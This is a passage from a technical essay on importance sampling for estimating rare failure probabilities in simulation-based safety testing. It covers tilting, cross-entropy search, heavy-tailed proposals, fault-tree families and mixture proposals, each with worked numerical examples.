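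Choosing another $\theta$ barely helps. The single mean that minimises the true variance is about 0.08, and it lowers that variance by only 4% compared with no tilt. An engineer who could calculate this would see that the family is unsuitable, but the calculation requires knowing about the left region.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on testing driving software and similar systems, proves a general version. It considers failure at $X \ge \gamma$ or $X \le -k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the proposal $N(\gamma, 1)$. The running example has $\gamma = 3$ and $k \approx 1.07$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error increases exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate approaches the probability of $X \ge \gamma$ alone, and with high probability the error estimated from the sample stays moderate.

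### When one tilt is enough

The limit of 3 on $k$ follows from the mirror image of the most likely failure point, $x^*$. Li and colleagues require that $x^*$ also be the failure closest to $-x^*$. In the example, the failure at 3 is 6 away from −3, so a left-hand region would have to begin beyond −9 to satisfy the condition. It begins at −3.2, which is 0.2 away from −3. Li and colleagues say this condition is hard to verify in high dimensions because it concerns the whole failure set, not just the neighbourhood of the point the optimiser found.

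John Sadowsky and James Bucklew gave the standard conditions for efficient tilting in 1990, using the idea of dominating points. For standard normal hazard variables, a set of points $a_1, \dots, a_r$ dominates the failure set if every failure $x$ satisfies

$$a_i \cdot (x - a_i) \ge 0$$

for at least one $i$, and if no point can be dropped without breaking this. In geometric terms, the engineer draws a flat boundary through each $a_i$, at right angles to the line from the origin, and every failure has to lie beyond at least one of these boundaries. For $a = 3$ the condition reads $x \ge 3$, which leaves out the whole left region, so −3.2 is a second dominating point.

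If there is only one dominating point, a single tilt to it is asymptotically efficient; if there are finitely many, a mixture with one tilt per point is asymptotically efficient. Sadowsky's *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (1996) later extended the optimality results for tilted distributions to a much more general setting. These theorems establish which tilts are sufficient once the dominating points are known, but they provide no test for whether the list of points is complete.

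*Rare event simulation for T-cell activation* (2009) notes that a convex failure set always has a single dominating point. A failure set is convex if, whenever two hazard settings cause a failure, every setting on the straight line between them does too. The failure set in the running example is not convex, since an error halfway between 3 and −3.2 is harmless. One safe run between two known failures is enough to disprove convexity. But an engineer who has seen only right-hand failures will find only more failures between them, so convexity will look plausible.

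A single failure region can also have several dominating points. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a ten-step random walk that fails if it exceeds a limit at any step. The failures form one connected region with ten dominating points, one for each step at which the walk can exceed the limit. An engineer who correctly counts one region would still need more than one tilt to satisfy the theorem.

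### The counterexamples and a defence of the single tilt

*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) proved that the change of distribution suggested by large deviations theory can be a bad proposal, with a variance that falls more slowly than that of plain simulation as the event becomes rarer. For years, researchers had commonly assumed that it would be a good one.

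One example from Glasserman and Wang adds up $m$ independent terms, each formed by subtracting an exponential variable with mean 1 from a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1. The event occurs when the average of the terms is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. The probability of the upper side shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.29m}$ and that of the lower side like $e^{-0.70m}$, so the recipe tilts towards the upper side, which is more likely. But the average squared weight then goes to infinity as $m$ increases. Calculating it from the distributions gives growth of about $e^{0.86m}$, which is in the thousands for $m = 10$. In plain Monte Carlo the corresponding quantity is the event probability, which never exceeds 1. Glasserman and Wang also gave an asymptotically efficient estimator that samples the two sides separately.

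Their result concerns variance, which Bai and colleagues argue is the wrong criterion. They reran the example with 10,000 samples and $m$ between 10 and 100, and the high-variance estimator gave almost the same answers as the efficient one. The lower side is so much less likely than the upper side that leaving it out hardly changes the total. The lower side inflates the variance only through draws that practically never happen.

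The two criteria would disagree widely if the left region in the running example began at −7 instead of −3.2. That region would then be about a billion times less likely than the right one, so missing it would not matter to the estimate. But the variance of the $N(3,1)$ sampler would still be about 190 times that of plain Monte Carlo.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, probabilistic efficiency. It requires the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability, using a number of runs that doesn't grow exponentially as the event becomes rarer. They prove that tilting to the most significant dominating points is enough to meet this standard. In their random-walk problem, the estimate at one noise level was $3.11 \times 10^{-4}$ with one dominating point and $3.20 \times 10^{-4}$ with all ten, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

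They also estimated how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. The noise affects 784 pixels. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computing, and an unknown number remained. Estimates using from 1 to 41 points were practically the same, and they agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever that was feasible. This is good evidence that the classical conditions can require a lot of unnecessary computation.

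The argument depends on the missed regions being much less likely than the region the tilt covers. In the running example, the left region accounts for 34% of failures. The theorem describes what happens as failures become rarer, which here means moving both thresholds outward in proportion.

| Thresholds | Share of failures on the left |
|---|---|
| 3 and −3.2 | 34% |
| 6 and −6.4 | 7% |
| 9 and −9.6 | 0.4% |

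The theorem is correct in the limit, but an agent that fails once in 500 runs is far from that limit. Bai and colleagues warn about underestimation and present their criterion as a complement to older criteria, mainly for problems where finding all dominating points is infeasible.

The defence also applies only to the total probability. A failure that makes up 0.4% of the total hardly affects the estimate, but it may be a separate fault with its own cause. An engineer who wants to repair that fault, or train the agent on it, needs to see it at least once.

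### Changing the tilt during a run

In many simulators, hazards arrive over time. For example, a car's sensor makes a small error at every moment, and the agent fails if the errors build up. The methods described so far fix one tilt before the run. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent Markov chains*, instead let the tilt at each step depend on what has happened so far. They proved that asymptotically optimal schemes of this kind exist in any number of dimensions under very mild conditions on the failure set, which need not be convex.

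Their *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling* (2005) explains how to construct such schemes. The best sampler corresponds to one player's strategy in a two-player game described by the Isaacs equation. The engineer needs only a subsolution, which is simpler than an exact solution. It satisfies the equation as an inequality and is no greater than zero at every failure when the run ends.

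To apply the construction to the running example, suppose that $X$ is the sum of 100 independent errors, each with variance 0.01. Let $s$ be the sum so far and $t$ the fraction of the run completed. Each dominating point has its own function:

$$W_{\text{right}}(s,t) = 18 - 6s - 9(1-t),$$

$$W_{\text{left}}(s,t) = 20.48 + 6.4s - 10.24(1-t).$$

At each step, the sampler uses the tilt whose function is smaller. The two functions are equal at $s = -0.1 - 0.1t$. Each run therefore starts with a tilt to the right and switches to the left tilt if the accumulated error drops below about −0.1 early on, or about −0.2 near the end. About a quarter of the runs end up going left. In practice, Dupuis and Wang blend the two tilts smoothly near the switching line. A run that drifts left by chance now continues under a proposal that makes this outcome likely, so its weight is no longer in the millions.

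This shows that tilting can handle several ways of failing, but the engineer had to put the point −3.2 into the second formula. Without it, only $W_{\text{right}}$ would remain, and its value at the end of a run that finishes at −3.2 would be 37.2. The guarantee requires a value of zero or less at every failure, so it would no longer apply, and the sampler would be the ordinary fixed tilt again. In general, the construction requires a set of half-spaces that together contain every failure, none of them containing a point more likely than the most likely failure.

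State-dependent tilting also requires a model of how the hazards develop. The 2005 theorem covers uniformly recurrent Markov chains, which are random processes that forget their starting point at a uniform rate. Dupuis and Wang acknowledge that this excludes many important processes. The theorem also requires the event to be defined by an average along the run, such as the average sensor error. The 2005 examples go beyond the theorem to include paths and queues, but each has a failure condition known in advance. A collision in a driving simulator depends on how the software reacts to every hazard, and nobody has a formula for that relationship.

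### Heavy-tailed hazards

Exponential tilting needs a finite $\kappa(\theta)$, so the base density must shrink faster than $e^{\theta x}$ grows. A normal density does this for every $\theta$. A heavy-tailed density shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so $\kappa(\theta)$ is infinite for every positive $\theta$. The Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, used earlier as an alternative model of the sensor error, cannot be tilted towards its tail because its density decreases only like $x^{-4}$. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), a tutorial, accordingly lists light tails among the conditions for using dominating points, along with the points being few and easy to find.

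Truncating the distribution at a maximum makes the integral finite but gives a poor proposal. If the maximum error is 100 and $\theta = 1$, more than 99% of the draws land within five units of the maximum. The sample then hardly ever includes the typical form of a failure that begins at an error of 3.

Sandeep Juneja and Perwez Shahabuddin developed hazard-rate twisting for such variables. (The "hazard rate" is a term from survival statistics and has nothing to do with dangerous conditions.) The method replaces $T(x) = x$ with a statistic that grows only as fast as the tail allows:

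$$\Lambda(x) = -\log P(X > x), \qquad q_\theta(x) = (1-\theta)\,p(x)\,e^{\theta\Lambda(x)}, \qquad 0 \le \theta < 1.$$

The twist changes the probability of exceeding any $x$ from $P(X > x)$ to $P(X > x)^{1-\theta}$. With $\theta = 0.9$, a tail that shrank like $x^{-3}$ shrinks like $x^{-0.3}$. Large values become common, but they remain spread out instead of clustering around one point.

Hazard-rate twisting also undersamples the neglected side much less severely. Suppose the sensor error follows the Student $t$ distribution, scaled to variance 1, and the engineer sets $\theta$ to 0.861 so that half of the draws are right-hand failures. The left region then has a probability of 0.0008, so 10,000 runs contain about eight left-hand failures, compared with 58 in plain Monte Carlo. The engineer would see from these failures that the car can also be hit from behind. However, the variance of the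 estimate is still about three times that of plain Monte Carlo, so the method is a poor way to estimate the total failure probability.

The improvement comes from twisting by $\Lambda(x)$ instead of $x$, not from the heavy tail. Far to the left, $\Lambda(x)$ is almost zero, so hazard-rate twisting multiplies the density there by about $1-\theta$. The exponential tilt to 3 divides the density by 1.3 million at −3.2 and by more farther left. If the engineer applied hazard-rate twisting to the original normal error, again with half the draws failing on the right, a left-hand failure would occur about once in 14,000 runs instead of once in 3.5 billion.

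## Fitting a proposal by cross-entropy

With exponential tilting, the engineer chooses which region to sample more heavily. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the late 1990s to estimate rare-event probabilities, uses simulation runs to make that choice. The engineer supplies a parametric family and a score function, and the method searches the family for the member closest to the ideal proposal. This requires less prior knowledge than tilting, but the search can only use failures and near misses it has already sampled.

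### The algorithm

Suppose the score $S(x)$ rises as a run gets closer to failing, and the agent fails when $S(x) \ge \gamma$. The engineer chooses $N$, the number of runs per round, and $\rho$, the fraction of those runs to keep. According to Kroese and colleagues, $\rho$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, and each fitting round can use far fewer runs than the final sample, for example 1,000 instead of 100,000. The method then works as follows.

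1. Draw $N$ settings of the hazard variables from the current proposal (the base distribution in the first round) and simulate each one.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep the worst fraction $\rho$. The lowest score among them is the threshold for this round. If it exceeds $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ instead, so that every failure stays in.
3. Calculate the importance weight of each kept run relative to the current proposal.
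4. Refit the family to the kept runs by weighted maximum likelihood. In other words, choose the member that makes these runs most probable, counting each run in proportion to its weight.
5. If the threshold is still below $\gamma$, return to step 1 with the new proposal. Otherwise, draw a fresh and larger sample from the new proposal and calculate the weighted estimate $\hat\ell$.

The intermediate thresholds are necessary because a batch from the base distribution may contain no failures to fit the proposal to. In Kroese and colleagues' project-scheduling problem from the first section, each activity lasts one unit of time on average, and the project fails if it takes 20 units or more. The thresholds were 7.05, 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and finally 20. By the last round, the fit had raised the mean length of one activity to 4.0 but that of another to only 1.2.

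The activity that hardly changed is on only one of the five paths through the project. That path has two activities, while the others have three, so it seldom causes a delay. Even so, under the fitted means, it overruns in about 0.65% of draws. One simple proposal can cover all five ways of being late because they all involve activities taking longer.

### Why the refit matches averages

The method measures the distance between the ideal proposal $q^*$ and a candidate $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

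$$D(q^*, q) = \int q^*(x)\,\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

Suppose the candidates form an exponential family,

$$q_\eta(x) = h(x)\,\exp\big(\eta \cdot T(x) - A(\eta)\big),$$

where $T(x)$ is a list of statistics, $\eta$ contains one parameter for each, $h$ is a fixed function and $A$ makes the density integrate to one. Exponential tilting is the case in which $h$ is the base density. Substituting this into the divergence gives

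$$D(q^*, q_\eta) = \text{constant} - \eta \cdot E_{q^*}[T(X)] + A(\eta).$$

The constant doesn't depend on $\eta$. The gradient of $A$ is the average of $T$ under $q_\eta$, just as the slope of $\kappa$ was for a tilt. Setting the gradient of the whole expression to zero therefore gives

$$E_{q_\eta}[T(X)] = E_{q^*}[T(X)].$$

This is a minimum because the second derivative of $A$ is the covariance matrix of $T$, which is positive semidefinite. So the best member of the family has the same average $T$ as the failures. If $T(x) = x$, the fit matches the mean of the failures, and if $T(x) = (x, x^2)$, it matches their mean and variance. Nothing else about the failure set affects the exact fit, including whether it consists of one region or two.

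The engineer doesn't know the averages under $q^*$, but can estimate them from a weighted sample:

$$E_{q^*}[T(X)] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i)\,T(x_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i)}.$$

This is the refit in step 4 once the threshold has reached $\gamma$. Kroese and colleagues regard such explicit formulas as the main advantage of cross-entropy over minimising the variance directly, which generally requires numerical optimisation. The cross-entropy criterion does not need a parametric family, and *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* develops a version without one.

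### The best member of a narrow family

In the running example, right-hand failures average 3.28 and make up 66% of the total, while left-hand failures average −3.47 and make up 34%. The mean of all failures is therefore 1.005. If the engineer fixes the variance at 1, the exact cross-entropy optimum is $N(1.005, 1)$, which is centred on harmless values between the two regions. If the engineer fits the variance too, the optimum has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.2. The table compares these two proposals with two others that a search can produce if it loses the left region (all figures calculated from the normal distribution).

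| Proposal | Draws that fail on the right | Draws that fail on the left | True variance compared with plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(1.005, 1)$, exact optimum with variance 1 | 2.3% | 0.0013% | 19 times larger |
| $N(1.005, 3.2^2)$, exact optimum with fitted variance | 27% | 9% | 46 times smaller |
| $N(3.28, 1)$, left region lost | 61% | $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$% | 13 million times larger |
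| $N(3.28, 0.27^2)$, left region lost | 86% | About $10^{-129}$% | Infinite |

In the first row, the family is too narrow. The search correctly finds $N(1.005, 1)$, the member closest to the ideal proposal, but plain Monte Carlo would still work better. Letting the variance change, as in the second row, solves the problem. That proposal needs about 1,100 runs for a relative error of 10%, against 49,000 for plain Monte Carlo, even though nearly two-thirds of its draws are harmless values.

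In *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Chan and Kroese describe a safer way to choose a proposal from a given family: select the member that gives the estimator the smallest variance. If the family includes the base distribution, this choice can never be worse than plain Monte Carlo. With the variance of the proposal fixed at 1, it would give the mean of 0.08 from the previous section, which barely tilts the base distribution. They say that minimizing variance and minimizing cross-entropy give very similar proposals in many settings. A large disagreement, as in this example, therefore suggests that the family is too narrow, but the engineer would see it only if the sample included failures from both regions.

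Another solution is to change the proposal family. In *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy*, Brereton, Chan and Kroese (2011) recommend mixtures when tilted distributions perform very badly, but add that a good mixture is hard to select.

### How the search loses a region

Suppose the search has reached $N(1.005, 1)$ and draws 1,000 runs. The expected numbers of failures are 23 on the right and 0.013 on the left. In about 99 batches out of 100, every failure is on the right, and the refit moves the mean to about 3.28. The new proposal reaches the left region about once in 22 billion draws, so later rounds won't correct the mistake.

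In the remaining batches, one left-hand failure appears, with an average weight of 53, while the 23 right-hand failures have a combined weight of about 1.35. The refit therefore moves the mean to about −3.2 and misses the right region instead. Either way, the search leaves the optimum after one round. Keeping it there would take enough runs to average over many left-hand failures, and one appears only about every 77,000 runs, compared with every 1,455 in plain Monte Carlo.

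The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises omissions, because the logarithm in its formula becomes very large where $q^*$ is positive and $q$ is nearly zero. Calculated exactly, the divergence is 2.6 units lower for $N(1.005, 1)$ than for $N(3.28, 1)$. But the algorithm estimates it from its own runs, and a region without any sampled failures adds nothing to the sum. When the sample contains only right-hand failures, with a weighted mean of 3.28, the estimate is 2.6 units lower for $N(3.28, 1)$.

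The fraction of runs that the engineer keeps can also stall the search. Let the score be the negative of the distance to the nearer failure region. If the search keeps the worst tenth, the threshold reaches the failure set only when at least a tenth of the draws fail. With a variance of 1, this requires a mean of at least 1.72 (or at most −1.92), but the exact refits never give a mean above 1.005. Even with unlimited samples, the search would stall at a mean of 0.40, with its threshold still 1.26 short of failure. In practice, a search with these settings can finish only if its samples happen to underrepresent one side.

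Keeping the worst hundredth avoids the stall, and with unlimited samples the search reaches $N(1.005, 1)$ in two rounds. Kroese and colleagues accordingly require a small enough $\rho$ to guarantee that the exact version terminates.

Fitting the variance as well makes the search much easier. If the search starts from the base distribution and keeps the worst tenth of the runs, the first refit gives a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The next 1,000 runs contain about 98 right-hand and 43 left-hand failures, enough to bring the fit close to the good proposal in the table's second row.

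The same family can still collapse from a worse start. If the search begins at $N(1.005, 1)$ with 1,000 runs and finds only right-hand failures, it fits their variance as well as their mean, and the result is close to $N(3.28, 0.27^2)$. The left region is then 24 standard deviations away. The family still contains a proposal that covers both regions, so this miss is due entirely to the search. The collapsed proposal also works badly for the right region, because its tail is so much thinner than the base distribution's that the weights grow without limit for larger errors, which makes the estimator's variance infinite.

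### Breakdown with many hazard variables

A search can go wrong even when there is only one failure region and the family fits it well. Chan and Kroese show this with $n$ independent on/off components, each on with probability 0.1. The rare event is that at least 60% of them are on. The proposal may give each component its own probability, but by symmetry the best value is the same for all, about 0.6.

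They compared the ordinary multi-level algorithm with a version that fits the family to draws from the ideal proposal. This version gets the draws from a Gibbs sampler, a Markov chain method that redraws one variable at a time while ensuring that the rare event still occurs. It then fits the family without weights.

With 50 components, the ordinary algorithm used 40,000 draws for fitting, four times as many as the version based on the ideal proposal, and its final estimator had about 20% more variance. With 80 components, its variance was more than 100 times that of the other version. Kroese and colleagues give typical estimates for the 80-component problem, where the true probability is $8.10 \times 10^{-28}$. The version based on the ideal proposal gave $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$. The ordinary algorithm gave $3 \times 10^{-28}$ with an estimated relative error of 30%, so the true value was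 more than five estimated standard errors away.

The weights cause this breakdown. Each weight is the product of one ratio per variable, so with many variables a few runs can have nearly all the weight in a batch, and the refit then follows those runs. Larger batches help, and Kroese and colleagues say fitting with 100,000 draws instead of 10,000 considerably improves the result. But the number of draws needed grows with the number of variables, and the F-16 simulation from the first section has 202 variables.

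Fitting to draws from the ideal proposal removes the weights, but it depends on the Markov chain reaching every failure region. In the running example, a chain that starts at a right-hand failure and proposes normal steps with a standard deviation of 1 would cross to the left at most about once in 3.5 billion steps. Its draws would average 3.28, and the fit would collapse as before. Running several chains in parallel would help only if one started at a left-hand failure. The Gibbs sampler also needs the failure condition as an explicit formula, which a driving simulator doesn't provide.

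Chan and Kroese do better on a larger problem by using knowledge of what drives the event. They estimate the probability of heavy losses on a portfolio of up to 1,000 loans. Earlier theory had shown that such losses depend mainly on two variables shared by all borrowers. Chan and Kroese therefore fit five parameters: both parameters of each shared variable, but only a common mean for the borrowers' individual risks. With 50,000 draws, the relative error stayed below 2% for probabilities as small as $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$. If the theory had overlooked a variable, the proposal family would have had no parameter for it.

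### Counting near misses as partial failures

Another method is also called improved cross-entropy. TUM's *Cross Entropy Method and Improved Cross Entropy Method*, a software page from the Technical University of Munich, credits it to a 2019 paper by Iason Papaioannou, Sebastian Geyer and Daniel Straub. It replaces the yes-or-no failure indicator with a smooth function. Let $g(x)$ be a measure of safety that is positive when the agent is safe and zero or less when it fails. The refit then uses

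$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g(x)}{\sigma}\right)$$

in place of $\mathbb{1}_F(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma = 1$, a run that misses failure by one unit counts as 0.16 of a failure. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it counts as 0.02, and as $\sigma$ goes to zero the function turns back into the indicator. The method reduces $\sigma$ from round to round, at a pace that keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

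This algorithm uses every run, whereas the ordinary one discards at least 90% of them in each intermediate round. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 draws from the base distribution contains a left-hand failure only half the time, but about 14 of the draws fall at −2.2 or below, within one unit of the left region. These runs pull the fit to the left before any left-hand failure has occurred.

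However, if $g$ measures only the gap in front, a draw at −2.2 is 5.2 units from failure and counts as one ten-millionth of a failure.

The smoothed refit can still follow a small sample too closely. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) addresses this problem for networks whose components have several possible states. The usual refit sets the probability of each state to its weighted share of the sample. A state that doesn't appear gets probability zero, so no later round can draw it and the final estimate may be biased. The paper's method adds a prior distribution over the parameters to reduce overfitting. A suitable prior gives every state a nonzero probability, even those missing from the sample.

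Smoothing also supplies a gradient, which a yes-or-no indicator lacks. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient to identify the few directions in which the outcome changes most, then fits a normal distribution in those directions only. According to the paper, existing families for cross-entropy are limited to around a hundred variables, and its method can handle more if only a few directions matter. However, the method requires gradients from the simulator and may miss a direction that matters only for failures far from the current samples.

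### A heavy-tailed start

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, change how the improved method explores by using a proposal that mixes the usual light-tailed distribution with a heavy-tailed one. At the start, every draw comes from the heavy-tailed distribution. Its share then falls along a cosine curve as $\sigma$ shrinks, reaching one half when $\sigma$ is half its initial value and approaching zero at the end.

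A rough calculation for the running example shows why a broad start helps. If the first 1,000 draws came from a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 29 would fail on the right and 25 on the left. The first fit would then use failures from both regions, although the engineer had not specified either.

Gao and Karniadakis compared their method with the standard improved one, using 1,000 runs per round and repeating each experiment 50 times. In the table, "error" is the difference between the average estimate and the reference value, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their average.

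| Test problem | Standard: error | Standard: spread | Safe: error | Safe: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite regions, 3.5 from the origin | 1.2% | 9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two opposite regions, 6.5 from the origin | 23% | 32% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Three regions, hardest setting | 24% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

The standard method already does well on the first problem, which resembles the running example. It fits a mixture of two distributions, one for each region, so the family is wide enough to cover both. The safe version's advantage grows as the regions move outward and failures become rarer.

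In the three-region problem, the light-tailed samples miss the third region. The standard method's estimates agreed with each other to within about 7% but were wrong by 24% on average, so an engineer who repeated the run to check the result would have been falsely reassured. Extra components don't help if no samples land in the missing region, and allowing six distributions in the mixture instead of three raised the error to 31%. The safe method reduced the error to 8%.

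These tests do not show how much of the improvement came from the heavy tail, because Gao and Karniadakis tested it only in combination with another change. The safe method also starts with 20 mixture components and removes unnecessary ones as it runs.

The heavy tail sends samples farther from the origin but not in new directions. The method describes each point by its direction and its distance from the origin, and each component uses the same distribution of directions for its light-tailed and heavy-tailed draws. If every component points to the right, the heavy-tailed draws will too. The share of heavy-tailed draws also shrinks toward zero, so the search is unlikely to find a region that it has missed by the late rounds.

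Finally, the heavy-tailed part helps less as the number of variables grows. With $d$ standard normal variables, nearly all the probability, including most of the probability of failure, lies in a thin shell about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Sampling farther out therefore finds little of the failure probability, and Gao and Karniadakis say that the heavy-tailed part offers little benefit in high dimensions.

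### Families built from fault trees

Engineers who know how a system can fail can build this knowledge into the family. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues do this in *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis* for a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. The system has 15 components, including water sources, heat exchangers and generators. They break down and are repaired at random times, and the system fails if the water boils away to a critical level.

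Their families use two ideas from fault tree analysis, a standard method for finding which combinations of faults make a system fail. A minimal cut set is a smallest group of components whose joint breakdown causes failure. One cut set contains the main power supply, the first water source and the third cooling line's diesel generator. Without the first source, only the third line can still draw water, and it has no power because the main supply and its generator are both down. A minimal path set is a smallest group of components that prevents failure if they all work. The pool has 69 cut sets and 8 path sets.

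The ideal proposal for such a system depends on the probability of eventual failure from each state. If a breakdown would make eventual failure five times as likely, the ideal proposal makes that breakdown happen at five times its normal rate. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Chennetier and colleagues replace them with simple functions whose parameters they fit by cross-entropy. One function depends on the number of broken components, another on the number of path sets with at least one broken component, and a third on the fraction of each cut set's components that are broken.

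| Sampling method | Runs | 95% confidence interval for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10 million | $1.51$ to $2.03 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Broken components | 10,000 | $1.37$ to $2.22 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Damaged path sets | 10,000 | $1.96$ to $2.03 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Broken share of cut sets | 10,000 | $1.10$ to $1.90 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The path-set family gave a much narrower interval than plain Monte Carlo with a thousandth of the runs. It was also stable when Chennetier and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment 50 times. They were surprised that the cut-set family did worse, and suggest that path sets are better suited to systems with many backups. The cut-set and path-set intervals don't overlap, so at least one of them misses the true value. The cut-set interval is more likely to be wrong, because poorly fitted proposals tend to give error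 estimates that are too small. Both families contain detailed knowledge of the pool, so the results depend on how engineers express that knowledge.

This approach can handle several failure modes at once. In a simpler test, the system fails if any of five components stays broken for too long, so it has five failure modes. With 1,000 runs, the path-set and cut-set families gave estimates within about 5% of each other and close to the plain Monte Carlo result from 10 million runs.

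Two features of the method also make the search less likely to collapse. Chennetier and colleagues warn that a poor starting proposal can misdirect the whole search, so they start with rates high enough to make an early breakdown reasonably likely. They also refit to all previous runs, not just the latest batch. In the running example, a left-hand failure from an initial batch of 1,000 base draws would then keep its weight of 1 in the next refit, while all the right-hand failures together would have a weight of about 2.7, so the fitted mean would remain between the regions. About half of such initial batches contain no left-hand failure, and searches that start from them would still collapse.

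An incomplete list of cut sets or path sets does less damage than a badly aimed tilt. If a component appears in none of the listed sets, its breakdown doesn't change the fitted function, so the proposal leaves its rate unchanged. Failures that start with that component remain about as frequent as in plain simulation, whereas the tilt towards 3 made left-hand failures more than a million times rarer. The estimate of their contribution may still be noisy, because the other components also affect the weights of those runs.

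Compiling the list can be difficult. Chennetier and colleagues did it by hand for the pool, but finding all the minimal sets of a system is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large system. They also assume that an additional breakdown can never bring a failed system back to a working state. A fault tree, like any other hazard list, leaves out the components that nobody has identified.

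## Mixtures that cover several failure regions

A mixture proposal is a weighted sum of several simpler distributions, usually normal ones. Each component can cover a different failure region, so a mixture can fit failure sets that a single tilted distribution can't. The engineer or the search algorithm still has to place a component on every region. Engineers commonly add a component that draws from the base distribution as a safeguard. This limits how much an overlooked region can distort the estimate, but it takes a long time to find that region.

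### One component per region

In the running example, a natural choice is

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,N(x;\,3,\,1) + \tfrac12\,N(x;\,-3.2,\,1).$$

For each draw, the simulator picks one of the two components at random and samples from it. The importance weight is still $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the density of the whole mixture, whichever component produced the draw. Half of the draws are failures, split evenly between the two regions. The variance is about 125 times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 390 runs instead of 49,000 (figures calculated from the normal distribution).

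The single wide normal distribution from the previous section reduced the variance only 46-fold. When both tails matter, *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommends using one component for each tail instead of a single wider distribution.

The components need only be roughly in the right place. The variance still falls 89-fold with the left component at −2 instead of −3.2, and 118-fold with it at −4. Dividing the draws 66 to 34, in the same proportion as the failures, improves the reduction only to about 142-fold. But the engineer has to know that the left region exists. He and Owen (2014) note in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* that for power systems and financial positions the components can represent "the specific failure mechanisms of which we are aware". An engineer who is aware only of the right-hand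 crash would use $N(3,1)$ alone.

### Fitting a mixture to weighted samples

A cross-entropy search can place the components automatically. With $K$ components, the proposal is

$$q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where the shares $\pi_k$ add up to one. The refit maximises $\sum_i w_i \log q(x_i)$ over the kept runs, as before, but the logarithm of a sum has no simple formula for its maximum. Expectation-maximisation (EM) solves the problem by alternating two steps. The expectation step calculates how much of each run belongs to each component, given the current parameters:

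$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,N(x_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,N(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

The maximisation step then refits each component to its part of the sample:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_{ik}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i r_{ik}}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i r_{ik}}.$$

Suppose the sample in the running example contains failures from both regions, in the correct proportions, and the two components start at 1 and −1 with variance 1. A failure at 3.28 then belongs 99.9% to the component on the right. After one cycle, the means are already close to 3.28 and −3.47, the averages of the two regions.

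EM only guarantees a local maximum, so its result depends on the starting points. If both components start with the same mean and variance, EM divides every run between them in the same proportions. They then stay identical, and the fit is again the single wide normal distribution. If the sample contains only right-hand failures, both components move to the right wherever they start.

In *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021) avoid some of these problems by fitting many normal distributions separately. They refit each distribution only to its own draws, but compute the weights using the average density of all the distributions. A draw far from the other distributions therefore gets a larger weight, which tends to keep the distributions apart. On a two-dimensional problem with four failure regions, 25 distributions gave a relative error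 of 2.3%. Two older methods, which move their distributions by resampling earlier draws, had errors of 5.4% and 66%.

### How many components, and what shape

Adding components doesn't always help. Gao and Karniadakis used the same four-region problem with the regions moved outward, which made failures much rarer. At the hardest setting, the standard improved cross-entropy method had an average error of 3.7% with two components and 58% with four, even though there were four regions. They suggest that the weights became unbalanced. At that setting, two of the regions contain more than 99% of the failure probability (calculated from the problem's formulas), so the two-component estimate could be accurate even with no samples from the other two.

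Their own method prunes its 20 starting components during the EM cycles. It changes the usual update of the shares to

$$\pi_k^{\text{new}} = \pi_k^{\text{EM}} + \beta\,\pi_k\Big(\ln \pi_k - \sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j\Big)$$

and deletes any component whose share falls to zero or below. Small components shrink and large ones grow. In the four-region test, the method had an error of 1.5%, though it also used the heavy-tailed draws described earlier.

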